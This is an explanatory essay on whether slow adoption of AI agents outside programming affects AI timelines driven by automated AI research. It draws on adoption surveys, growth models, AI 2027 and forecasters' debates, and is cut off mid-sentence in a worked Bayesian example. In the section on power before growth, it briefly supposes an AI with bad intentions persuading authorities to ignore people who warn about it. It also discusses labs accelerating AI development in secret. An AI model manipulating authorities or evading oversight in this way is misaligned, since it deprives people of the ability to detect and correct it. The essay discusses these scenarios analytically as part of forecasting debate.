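# Does broad adoption of AI agents matter for timelines driven by automated AI research?

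## Agents, adoption and automated research explained

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, building, running and analysing the experiments that improve AI. Several leading AI companies are openly working towards it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September progress report, gives March 2028 as the target date for an "automated AI researcher". Some forecasters expect such a system to set off a loop, known as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further. The idea dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) quote him in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

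The same companies sell AI agents to the public. Outside programming, consumers and firms have adopted them more slowly than the companies predicted. Some people who forecast when very powerful AI will arrive think this hardly matters, because the decisive research happens inside a few laboratories. Others think the agents lack abilities that research also needs.

### What an agent is

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or browser. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing program, for example, the model writes a command to open the relevant file. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next command. This repeats until the program works or the agent stops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model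 "scaffolding".

There is no agreed definition beyond this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty products, sets four tests: an agent must work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into parts, change things in its surroundings, and adapt to new tasks. Three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions are enough to pass the second test, and a system can pass the first while still leaving critical decisions to its user, so the word "agent" covers a very wide range of competence. The catalogue leaves out systems that companies keep for internal use, which matter most for research inside laboratories.

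Broad adoption means that consumers and companies outside the AI laboratories regularly use agents for real work, rather than just trying them out. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey that Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, which is compatible with very little adoption in this sense.

In January 2025 Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later Newport reviewed this and similar predictions in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become impressively good, but other kinds of work had no equivalent. Newport gives the example of ChatGPT Agent, a general-purpose product, which spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick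 a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Its paying weekly users fell from four million to under one million within months, according to Palazzolo and Muppidi of The Information in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?* Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that autumn that "Decade of the Agent" would be a more accurate label. Two months later he tried some new agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind, a reversal that 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats as a sign of how fast the evidence moved. But he was talking about programming, and as late as September 2026 an economics paper, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), still described AI's economic impact beyond narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing as disappointing.

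### Transformative AI and the two meanings of "timeline"

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. This is a very high bar, as *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) shows. It charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

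Karnofsky gave two definitions. The first, given above, is based on effects, and the second mostly on ability. Under the second, an AI system qualifies if, for example, it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that brings about such a transition. It also qualifies if it could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. Karnofsky thought that a system meeting the second definition would quite likely meet the first, but granted that neither strictly implies the other. An AI able to do most jobs changes little while nobody uses it. The definition in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also separates ability from use, since machines that outperform people at every economically valuable task would, "if implemented", fully automate human labour.

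This is why a timeline can mean two things. A timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when a stated level of AI capability or effect arrives, and the capability and the effect may arrive years apart. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts a capability. Clark puts the chance at 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will exist that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses the word for the other date, the one at which AI has truly transformative effects on the world. Someone could accept Clark's forecast and still expect an ordinary-looking economy in 2035 without any contradiction. (Muehlhauser complicates this a little. On that account a forecast of transformative AI can come true before the impact has happened, provided the impact is more or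 less "locked in".)

There is disagreement about how long broad adoption will lag behind capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, calls this the "diffusion crux". One view is that even partial automation of mental work speeds up adoption, so the gap could be short by historical standards. The other is that regulatory approval, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure will hold adoption back however capable the systems are. Electricity, for example, took decades to show up in measured productivity. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* takes the second view, arguing that even after general-purpose AI crosses some agreed threshold, industries will need many complementary innovations before it makes them more productive.

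Current evidence for a gap between what AI can do and how much it is used is ambiguous. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Use may be lagging behind ability, or AI may never have had the ability because the benchmark missed what makes the jobs hard. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* is closer to the second explanation.

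Slow adoption delays AI's economic effects almost by definition, since AI changes an economy mainly where people use it. People disagree more about whether slow adoption also delays the development of more capable AI, and whether adoption would stay slow once much more capable systems existed.

### What AI research consists of

Whether agents can take over AI research depends on what the work involves, but forecasters have mostly relied on proxies such as computing power or the length of coding tasks that a model can finish. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticizes these proxies and tries to list the work itself. (O*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, but its entries for computer scientists are far too vague for this purpose.) A model that can fine-tune a small language model, for example, has not shown that it can do the much harder work of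 coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code and with no clear criterion of success.

Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six phases. The examples below draw on its descriptions and those of Toner and colleagues.

- Decide: settle what to work on, what to continue and where resources go. A typical task is judging whether a training recipe that worked on a small model deserves a large and expensive run.
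- Design: turn an idea into a plan, for instance an experiment that would test whether a new technique improves performance.
- Build: write the code and assemble the data. One employee of an AI company told the workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models.
- Run: carry out training and testing, and keep the hardware and the services on it working. Someone has to watch a training run in progress, notice when it goes wrong and bring it back to health.
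- Analyse: work out what the results mean, including the unexpected ones.
- Communicate: pass on findings and decisions, for example in a memo of key takeaways.

Companies split this work between two overlapping jobs. Research engineers do most of the building and running, while research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and try to explain unexpected results. AI has so far helped most with the engineering, particularly the coding. Clark thinks AI can already automate a very large share of the engineering, perhaps all of it, but leaves open how much of the scientists' work it can do.

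The list describes how people do research now, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI systems might do it differently. For example, they may not need memos if they have other ways of sharing what they find. New tasks could also appear. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that people might shift towards checking that AI systems have designed and run their experiments correctly, which is hardly a separate job today.

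### Three degrees of automation

Toner and colleagues apply the term "automated" to any use of AI that accelerates AI research, and by that standard automation is already well under way. The forecasts of explosive progress depend on a much stronger form of automation, so it helps to distinguish three degrees.

An assistant speeds up a person who is still doing the work, for example by suggesting a few lines of code, looking something up or tidying a draft. An agent can complete an assigned task, such as finding out why a run crashed, but a person chooses the task and decides what to do with the result. A system that runs the whole research cycle chooses the question, performs the experiment, interprets the outcome and uses it to pick the next question. In the most automated case, Chan and colleagues describe teams of artificial researchers carrying out every part of the process.

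Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. An assistant scores about 1 or 2, and an agent working to instructions scores 3 or 4. At 3, a person still puts the pieces together, and at 4, the person mainly supervises and approves. To run the whole cycle, AI needs a 5 on every essential task, including the ones under Decide, because otherwise the laboratory would still have to wait for people to do some of the work.

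OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of building one. Its next goal is a more capable system, an automated researcher, planned for 2028. OpenAI reports that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output.

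### The two positions

According to the laboratory argument, automated research inside laboratories sets the timeline, so broad adoption is weak evidence about it. A company can use a new model for its own research before releasing it, and its staff know best what the model can do. If that research speeds up enough, far more capable systems follow, regardless of how useful other professions found the earlier ones. Toner and colleagues consider an extreme scenario possible in which the acceleration happens in secret and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world.

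According to the shared-requirements reply, automating research requires the same missing abilities that hold agents back in other jobs, such as insurance work. These include staying reliable over weeks of work, remembering past failures and coping with vague instructions. The workshop report gives this view some support. It lists the ability to handle long and "messy" tasks and to learn on the fly as likely prerequisites for highly automated AI research, and describes current weaknesses of this kind as limits on AI's usefulness for many tasks, including research.

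The two sides therefore disagree about how much AI research differs from other work. Laboratories have abundant data on their own work and much less on everyone else's, so they might automate research first and then struggle to apply the resulting systems elsewhere. That possibility supports the laboratory argument about when the capability will arrive but weakens it about when the effects will follow, because the systems would still need data and trial and error in each new field.

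### Adoption as evidence and adoption as cause

Adoption could matter to a timeline in two ways, which arguments often conflate. It can be evidence of what agents are able to do. If a firm gives up on an agent because it keeps losing track of long jobs, outsiders learn about the agent's limits. Adoption can also cause progress, as when customers' subscriptions pay for the chips on which a laboratory tests its next idea, or when use gives agents experience to learn from. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, gives the example of an agent that books travel, which has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures.

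An organisation's decision about adopting agents can affect the developer's resources without being evidence of what the agents can do. If a hospital bans agents under its privacy rules, the developer goes without the hospital's money and data, but the ban is not evidence about the agents' ability. It is an example of friction, meaning anything other than lack of ability that slows the use of a capable system. Conversely, a company that buys ten thousand licences its staff never open funds the developer but provides no evidence that the agents work.

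## The argument that adoption can be set aside

Someone can accept the laboratory argument and still think that agents are bad at most jobs, or that companies will take decades to adopt them. The argument has four premises:

1. Automated AI research sets the date that matters.
2. Laboratories can put agents to work on their own research without the friction that other firms face.
3. Agents will soon be able to do that research, even if they still fail at many other jobs.
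4. The resulting speed-up is large and sustains itself without outside customers.

If all four are true, slow uptake by consumers and companies is weak evidence about timelines and does little to lengthen them.

The conclusion needs every premise, but the reason firms are not using agents determines how much it relies on premises 2 and 3. Suppose agents could already process insurance claims, and only privacy rules and old software prevent insurers from using them. The argument then depends on laboratories being free of such obstacles, and it hardly matters whether research is easier for an agent than insurance. Now suppose insurers reject agents because the agents lose track of long claims. Having fewer obstacles would not solve that problem for a laboratory, so the argument depends on agents being able to do research despite it.

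The consequences depend on which premise is false. If the date that matters is when AI transforms the economy, slow uptake can delay it even if premises 2 to 4 are true. If laboratories face as much friction as other firms, slow uptake elsewhere is a fair guide to how quickly they will automate their own work. If research requires the same abilities that agents lack in other jobs, an insurer's failed trial of agents is indirect evidence about their ability to do research. This last point is the shared-requirements reply.

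Premise 4 would be false if the research needs customers to pay for it, because poor sales would then slow it down, or if a shortage of something that research alone cannot supply, such as chips, limits the speed-up. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes how progress would go under such a shortage. AI systems would get a little more intelligent, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use that to get a little more intelligent again, over decades. Broad adoption would then be part of the process that produces better AI, so a forecaster could not set it aside.

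### Where the argument comes from

Part of the argument goes back to *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticised a common way of using GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) to reason about AI. People had told him, for example, that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to world growth.

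Kokotajlo answered that we should watch for the "point of no return", the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, rather than for growth. He argued that advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but perhaps through different capabilities and after different delays, so there is no particular reason to expect them at the same time. He compared forecasting AI from growth trends to forecasting fossil fuel consumption from temperature trends.

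The post supports less than the laboratory argument claims. Automated research is only one of several routes by which Kokotajlo thought the point of no return might come first. The post is also about growth, a much cruder measure than adoption, since a technology can have millions of paying users without visibly affecting world GDP. Kokotajlo considers the objection that people could watch AI companies' valuations instead, and agrees that these would be a significantly better guide.

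Just over four years later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, put automated research at the centre. In mid-2025 the first computer-using agents go on sale but attract few users, because they are unreliable and the good ones are expensive. OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research. It has plenty of its own code to train them on, and automatic feedback is easy to provide for coding.

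By early 2026, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing power) by 50%. Agent-1 is still bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before. But a day's work can usually be divided into smaller pieces, so researchers who manage Agent-1 carefully get a lot of useful work from it. This is the scenario's version of premise 3.

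In January 2027 a successor triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain keeps it in-house. By March, 200,000 copies of the next model do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed, although bottlenecks limit the overall speedup to a factor of four. OpenBrain releases a cheaper version, which can do many remote jobs, to the public only in July. By then AI systems are doing most of the company's research, and in September they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

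So the general-purpose remote worker arrives after self-improvement has begun, and nobody in the story would have worried about its absence in 2026. But OpenBrain does have customers. AI companies' revenues triple during 2025, annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion, and by late 2026 AI is taking work from junior programmers. Premise 4 therefore describes only the later part of the scenario, after OpenBrain has acquired enormous computing power.

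*AI 2027* acknowledges that much of it is guesswork, but some of its predictions can be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. These results cover only the opening chapters, so they don't show whether the automated research loop in the later ones would work.

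The forecasters have since become more confident about the loop. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive sometime in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters were influenced most by an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, not by anything about agents in other industries.

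The AI Futures Project, the group behind these forecasts, says in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the military, and much less on adoption by everyone else. Inside the laboratories, it argues, worries about slow adoption "lose most of their force", because laboratories face little regulation and their staff are unusually good at using AI.

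The same essay makes a separate claim that adoption outside the laboratories is fast. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital arranging it. This is good evidence against the idea that cautious institutions can keep AI out, but it isn't evidence about agents, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is still doing the job.

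Even these forecasters give some weight to adoption. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added revenue as a candidate method for forecasting when AI will fully automate coding, though they prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In practice, they set adoption aside only in a fairly narrow sense. They treat strong sales of coding agents as some evidence about timelines, but give little weight to weak sales of agents that book holidays.

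### How much growth comes from research

Premise 1 is the one that economists tend to dispute. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett do so in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from 2025. (R&D is research and development.)

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes roughly 0.2 percentage points of that to R&D funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add about another 0.2 points for public R&D, which is much smaller but has wider benefits. Together, private and public R&D account for about 0.4 points, or around 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest came from factors such as better management and learning by doing.

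Erdil and Barnett expect the value of AI to follow the same pattern. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which they put at roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. A company whose AI could do any job would therefore create more value by selling it widely than by reserving it for research. It would also keep a larger share of that value, because much of the benefit of a discovery goes to other firms.

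Research can still matter a great deal even if it matters less in this comparison. Erdil and Barnett agree that a technology that automated all R&D and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. That could exceed the recent rate of productivity growth.

The historical 20% is also a doubtful guide to AI because it describes human researchers, who take decades to train and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. Critics of the essay have pointed this out and added that economic value may be the wrong measure. Automated research into weapons, chips or hacking could give one country a large advantage over another before it had done much for consumers.

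A more basic gap in the argument is that the main source of AI's value need not determine the date. If 95% of the value eventually came from AI doing ordinary jobs, but AI could do those jobs only after automated research had improved it, anyone forecasting the date would still have to watch the research. To close this gap, Erdil and Barnett need two further claims: that a researcher's job is at least as hard to automate as most others, and that AI research would soon run short of computing power for experiments.

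If those claims are right, ordinary jobs will be automated first. Erdil and Barnett predict a "diffuse and salient" transition, in which several disruptive waves of automation pass through the labour market before technology takes off. This is almost the reverse of the order in *AI 2027*, and it changes what we can infer from adoption. If the waves have to come first, their absence means that transformative AI is not close.

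Critics give an economic reason to expect AI research to be automated before AI agents are broadly adopted. The first AI systems that can replace a remote worker may be expensive to run and in short supply. Companies would then use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are among the best-paid employees.

### Weak links

Even if AI becomes very capable, an economy may change slowly while some tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of growth around this idea. Leaving out a general productivity term and the weights on different tasks, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task like this:

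Y = (∫ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are "weak links", meaning the economy needs all of them and an unlimited supply of some cannot make up for a shortage of the rest.

The effect is easiest to see when σ is one half, because the formula then reduces to 1/Y = the average of 1/Yᵢ. Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, so total output is also 1. If machines then do half of the tasks without limit and people continue with the other half as before, total output rises to 2. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, it rises to 4, a large but finite gain.

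Jones and Tonetti calibrate the full model to about seventy years of American data and then run it forwards, with automation spreading through research as well as production. Growth eventually accelerates to at least 5% a year, but this takes a long time. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

They warn that these numbers are very preliminary, mainly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines have taken over in the past. A supporter of the laboratory argument would object instead that the model is calibrated to history, while premises 3 and 4 predict a break with history. If AI could do nearly every task by 2030, the historical pace of automation would be irrelevant. The model is more useful as a warning about partial automation, since even brilliant automated researchers would leave most of the economy's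 weak links in place until someone automated those too.

Jones and Tonetti simulate a path on which machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in finite time. They also simulate one on which people always have to perform a small set of tasks, which holds growth down permanently, and one in between. Output per person looks very similar on all of these paths for the next 75 years. Slow growth in the 2030s would be compatible with any of them, so their model supports Kokotajlo on this point.

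### Organisations that change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more concerned with organisations than with the tasks that Jones and Tonetti treat as weak links. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of societal change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves.

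Their example is medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If trials are the slow step, doubling a laboratory's number of candidate drugs may do little for patients by the end of the decade.

Kapoor and colleagues do not regard this delay as fixed. They criticise people who point to a bottleneck and treat the discussion as finished, and they want to know whether simulated testing or different regulatory procedures could shorten the trials. They are equally critical of "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will simply remove such obstacles. They see slow adoption as a problem that people can work on, and they think how well people do so will affect when the benefits arrive.

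Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might automate AI research, and they plan to test for it regularly. This does not undermine their main claim, because they had already written that their argument for slow impact holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's reply to them). In their view, benefits and risks come mostly from putting AI to use. Someone who believes this could accept premises 2, 3 and 4 in full and still reject the conclusion.

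The AI Futures Project replies that a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to overcome the other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is plausible for some of the delay, since a persuasive enough system might get a cancer trial approved in a week. But persuasion would not shorten the wait to see whether a tumour returns, so the reply holds only if superintelligence can also replace much of the waiting with prediction. Nobody has evidence yet on whether it can, and the answer may differ a lot between fields such as medicine and software.

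### Power before growth

Kokotajlo answers that a few actors could do something decisive long before the whole economy had changed, and *Against GDP* gives several examples. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is useless as a replacement for office workers, but it might be worth the money as the adviser behind a political faction. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market. And an AI with bad intentions would not need to conquer anybody if it could persuade the authorities to ignore the few people warning about it, which is much easier than speeding up the world economy.

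Kokotajlo also cites a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. If there was a point of no return for the peoples they colonised, it came well before anyone could have seen it in GDP. He admits that the analogy is far from perfect and other cases might support the opposite conclusion.

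The obvious objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take over the world, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to automate about 30% of the tasks people do (a rough illustration, not an estimate) to accelerate growth, and that by then it would not be surprising if it could also do the few things needed for a point of no return. The order depends on which abilities AI gains first, and neither economic theory nor history settles that.

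These examples make a good case that growth figures could come too late to be a warning, but a much weaker case for ignoring adoption. In one of Kokotajlo's own scenarios, AI passes the point of no return before growth accelerates, but by then weaker AI systems have "incredibly profitable applications" and everybody is alarmed. Someone in that world could see what was happening from AI companies' sales, but not from GDP alone.

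Adoption is uninformative only in the examples that involve secrecy or a very sudden jump in ability. *AI 2027* has some of both, because OpenBrain withholds its best models just as they start to improve quickly. How likely this is depends on premises 3 and 4.

### Which date is meant

The two sides often forecast different things. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. *The missing quadrant*, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published the same day, is about how quickly society will change as a result. Both groups could therefore be right about their main claims.

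*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, compares Kapoor and Narayanan's expectations with those of three *AI 2027* authors. It uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that until strong AGI exists, AI will spread through the economy fairly gradually, as industries become convinced that it is reliable and build the systems to use it. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the world will not be normal at all.

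Nobody on either side would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Yet the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 (they have since moved their forecasts earlier). They therefore accepted that agents might keep failing at simple errands until shortly before AI could do almost everything. Both sides expected gradual adoption in the meantime, so gradual adoption in 2026 is only weak evidence for either view.

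Premise 1 is fairly safe if the date in question is when very capable AI exists. AI research makes AI more capable, so automating it would bring that date forward, and the doubts are about premises 2 to 4. If the date is when AI transforms the economy, premise 1 must also assume that the effects follow the capability quickly, which Erdil and Barnett, Jones and Tonetti, and Kapoor and colleagues all give reasons to doubt. Kokotajlo's point of no return falls somewhere in between, because it is an effect on the world but might need only a handful of users.

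So defining transformative AI by its effects also does not fit naturally with the laboratory argument. Someone who uses that definition and says that adoption does not matter has to explain how AI could have such effects with few people using it, or why people who were slow to use earlier agents would be quick to use later ones. The second is easier to defend, because an agent that works with no special preparation is simpler to adopt than one that needs constant checking. Uptake of today's agents may therefore be a poor guide to uptake of much better ones, although easier adoption would not shorten a clinical trial.

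Even after everyone has specified a date, they still disagree about whether strong AGI will be developed inside a laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan think it will instead take a feedback loop with the real world, and that this loop will limit how fast AI can improve. If they are right, slow adoption delays strong AGI as well as its effects. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, without waiting for the rest of the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement occurs.

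## What slow adoption is evidence of

Whether AI adoption is slow as of late 2026 depends on what one counts. Most official figures cover AI of any kind, while the argument from slow adoption is about agents.

### How slow adoption is

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. The new wording explains that jump, but the growth since then reflects wider adoption. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the survey results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 20.6%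 in mid-May and 24.6% at the start of October 2026.

The Bureau then changed the question again, because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms are now unsure whether they use it, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the uncertainty.

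Large firms have adopted AI faster than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time and found that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. Among firms with fewer than five employees, it was 23.3%. These figures make an earlier reading of the same survey out of date. In September 2025, a chart had seemed to show adoption by large firms starting to decline, and some people took this as a sign that the boom was ending.

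Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI, a second survey found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and the Atlanta Fed found that about 78% of firms, weighted by headcount, used AI. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains most of the gap. The Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 staff. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by headcount, so if one executive at the bank reports some use, the bank's full weight of 40,000 counts toward adoption.

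*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but more than a third of them worked for companies with over $1 billion in revenue. It also reports that 55.9% of the American businesses in the payment records of Ramp, a corporate spending company, paid for an AI product in September 2026. Some of those businesses will have paid for subscriptions that nobody uses, and other businesses use free tools that don't appear in the records.

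AI adoption among British businesses doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to Ingham (2026), *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The 32% figure comes from 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April 2026 for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026).

So "slow" is now a much better description of how much work firms hand over to AI than of how many firms use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer set of questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three business functions or fewer. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and most of those that had replaced any tasks had replaced only a few. Only about one firm in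 ten answered the survey, which could bias the results in either direction.

Executives report much the same. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a noticeable gain but far smaller than an industrial revolution would bring.

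None of these surveys separates agents from other kinds of AI. A firm that used a chatbot to polish one advertisement and a firm whose agents handle every refund both count as using AI. The official figures also barely show that coding agents are ahead of other kinds. Among firms using AI, 41% used it in IT and 52% in sales and marketing, but the survey doesn't measure how much work AI does in each. The clearest sign of AI's use in coding is in Tabarrok's figures on jobs. Overall, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the information sector, which includes software publishing, was the only one where the share was below 92%.

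The detailed surveys also mostly describe the winter of 2025–26, before another year of better models, so they could understate what firms delegate to agents now. We therefore need to explain why, about a year ago, use was broad and growing fast but delegation outside programming was shallow.

### The missing personal assistants

Forecasters were already arguing about this gap when it was more obvious. In a 2023 dialogue, *AI Timelines*, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their median forecasts were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Cotra returned to the subject in the dialogue's comments around the start of 2025.

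She was surprised that agents were getting through the benchmarks she had helped to fund about twice as fast as she had predicted, and this shortened her timelines substantially. But she was also surprised that she still could not buy an agent that booked flights, reserved restaurant tables and did simple shopping well enough for her to use it. She had expected to have one before agents could do programming tasks lasting more than an hour.

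Cotra suggested to Kokotajlo that both of them would probably have shortened their timelines at least slightly if working personal assistants had arrived in 2024. By the rules of probability, the lack of such assistants then had to lengthen their timelines at least slightly. The size of the change depends on how someone thinks personal assistants and superintelligence are connected. Many people strongly believe that superintelligence by 2027 would have required personal assistants by 2024. Cotra thought Kokotajlo hardly believed this at all, and placed herself somewhere in the middle. She wrote that her timelines would have matched his if she had seen both the assistants and the fast benchmark progress.

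Kokotajlo called this reasonable, but pointed out that he had never predicted such assistants for 2024. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, the age of the AI assistant begins only in 2026. Even then, he said, he had expected widespread and genuinely useful assistants "about a year or two before superintelligence". He thought a company whose assistant had been popular for two years should be able to work out how to make a better version that dramatically sped up its own research, though he had no general theory about the order in which technologies arrive.

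If Kokotajlo's 2021 view is right, the absence of assistants is evidence only about the near future. Their absence in 2024 would be a reason to doubt superintelligence in 2025 but would have little bearing on 2028. If assistants keep failing, the view becomes harder to reconcile with short timelines. Someone who still held it at the end of 2026, and thought that assistants were not yet good enough to count, would have to doubt superintelligence in 2027. The *AI 2027* team seems to have moved away from this view, since it later agreed in *Asterisk* that an agent might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

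Cotra also raised an argument she often heard from sceptics, that AI is too unreliable and risky for people to use, so real effects, including faster research, will take much longer than forecasters like Kokotajlo think. She had dismissed this argument, but it now matched her experience. Kokotajlo replied that he had never claimed AI was reliable yet. He expected that by the end of 2025 an agent would do extremely well on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and write machine learning papers by itself. The papers would often be buggy and nearly always unimportant, and AI companies would dismiss the idea of giving the agent chips and leaving it to work. He guessed that agents could do research reliably about two years after that.

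Kokotajlo's model predicts disappointing agents for most of the period before research takes off, which is why the missing assistants changed his view so little. He gave dates, so his forecast can still be tested. But anyone who expects poor uptake until almost the last moment can't claim it as support, and has to find a different early sign that the forecast is wrong.

### A worked example

Some numbers make it easier to see how much is at stake. All of those below are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will be automated within three years, and then learns that firms have been slow to hand work to agents. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

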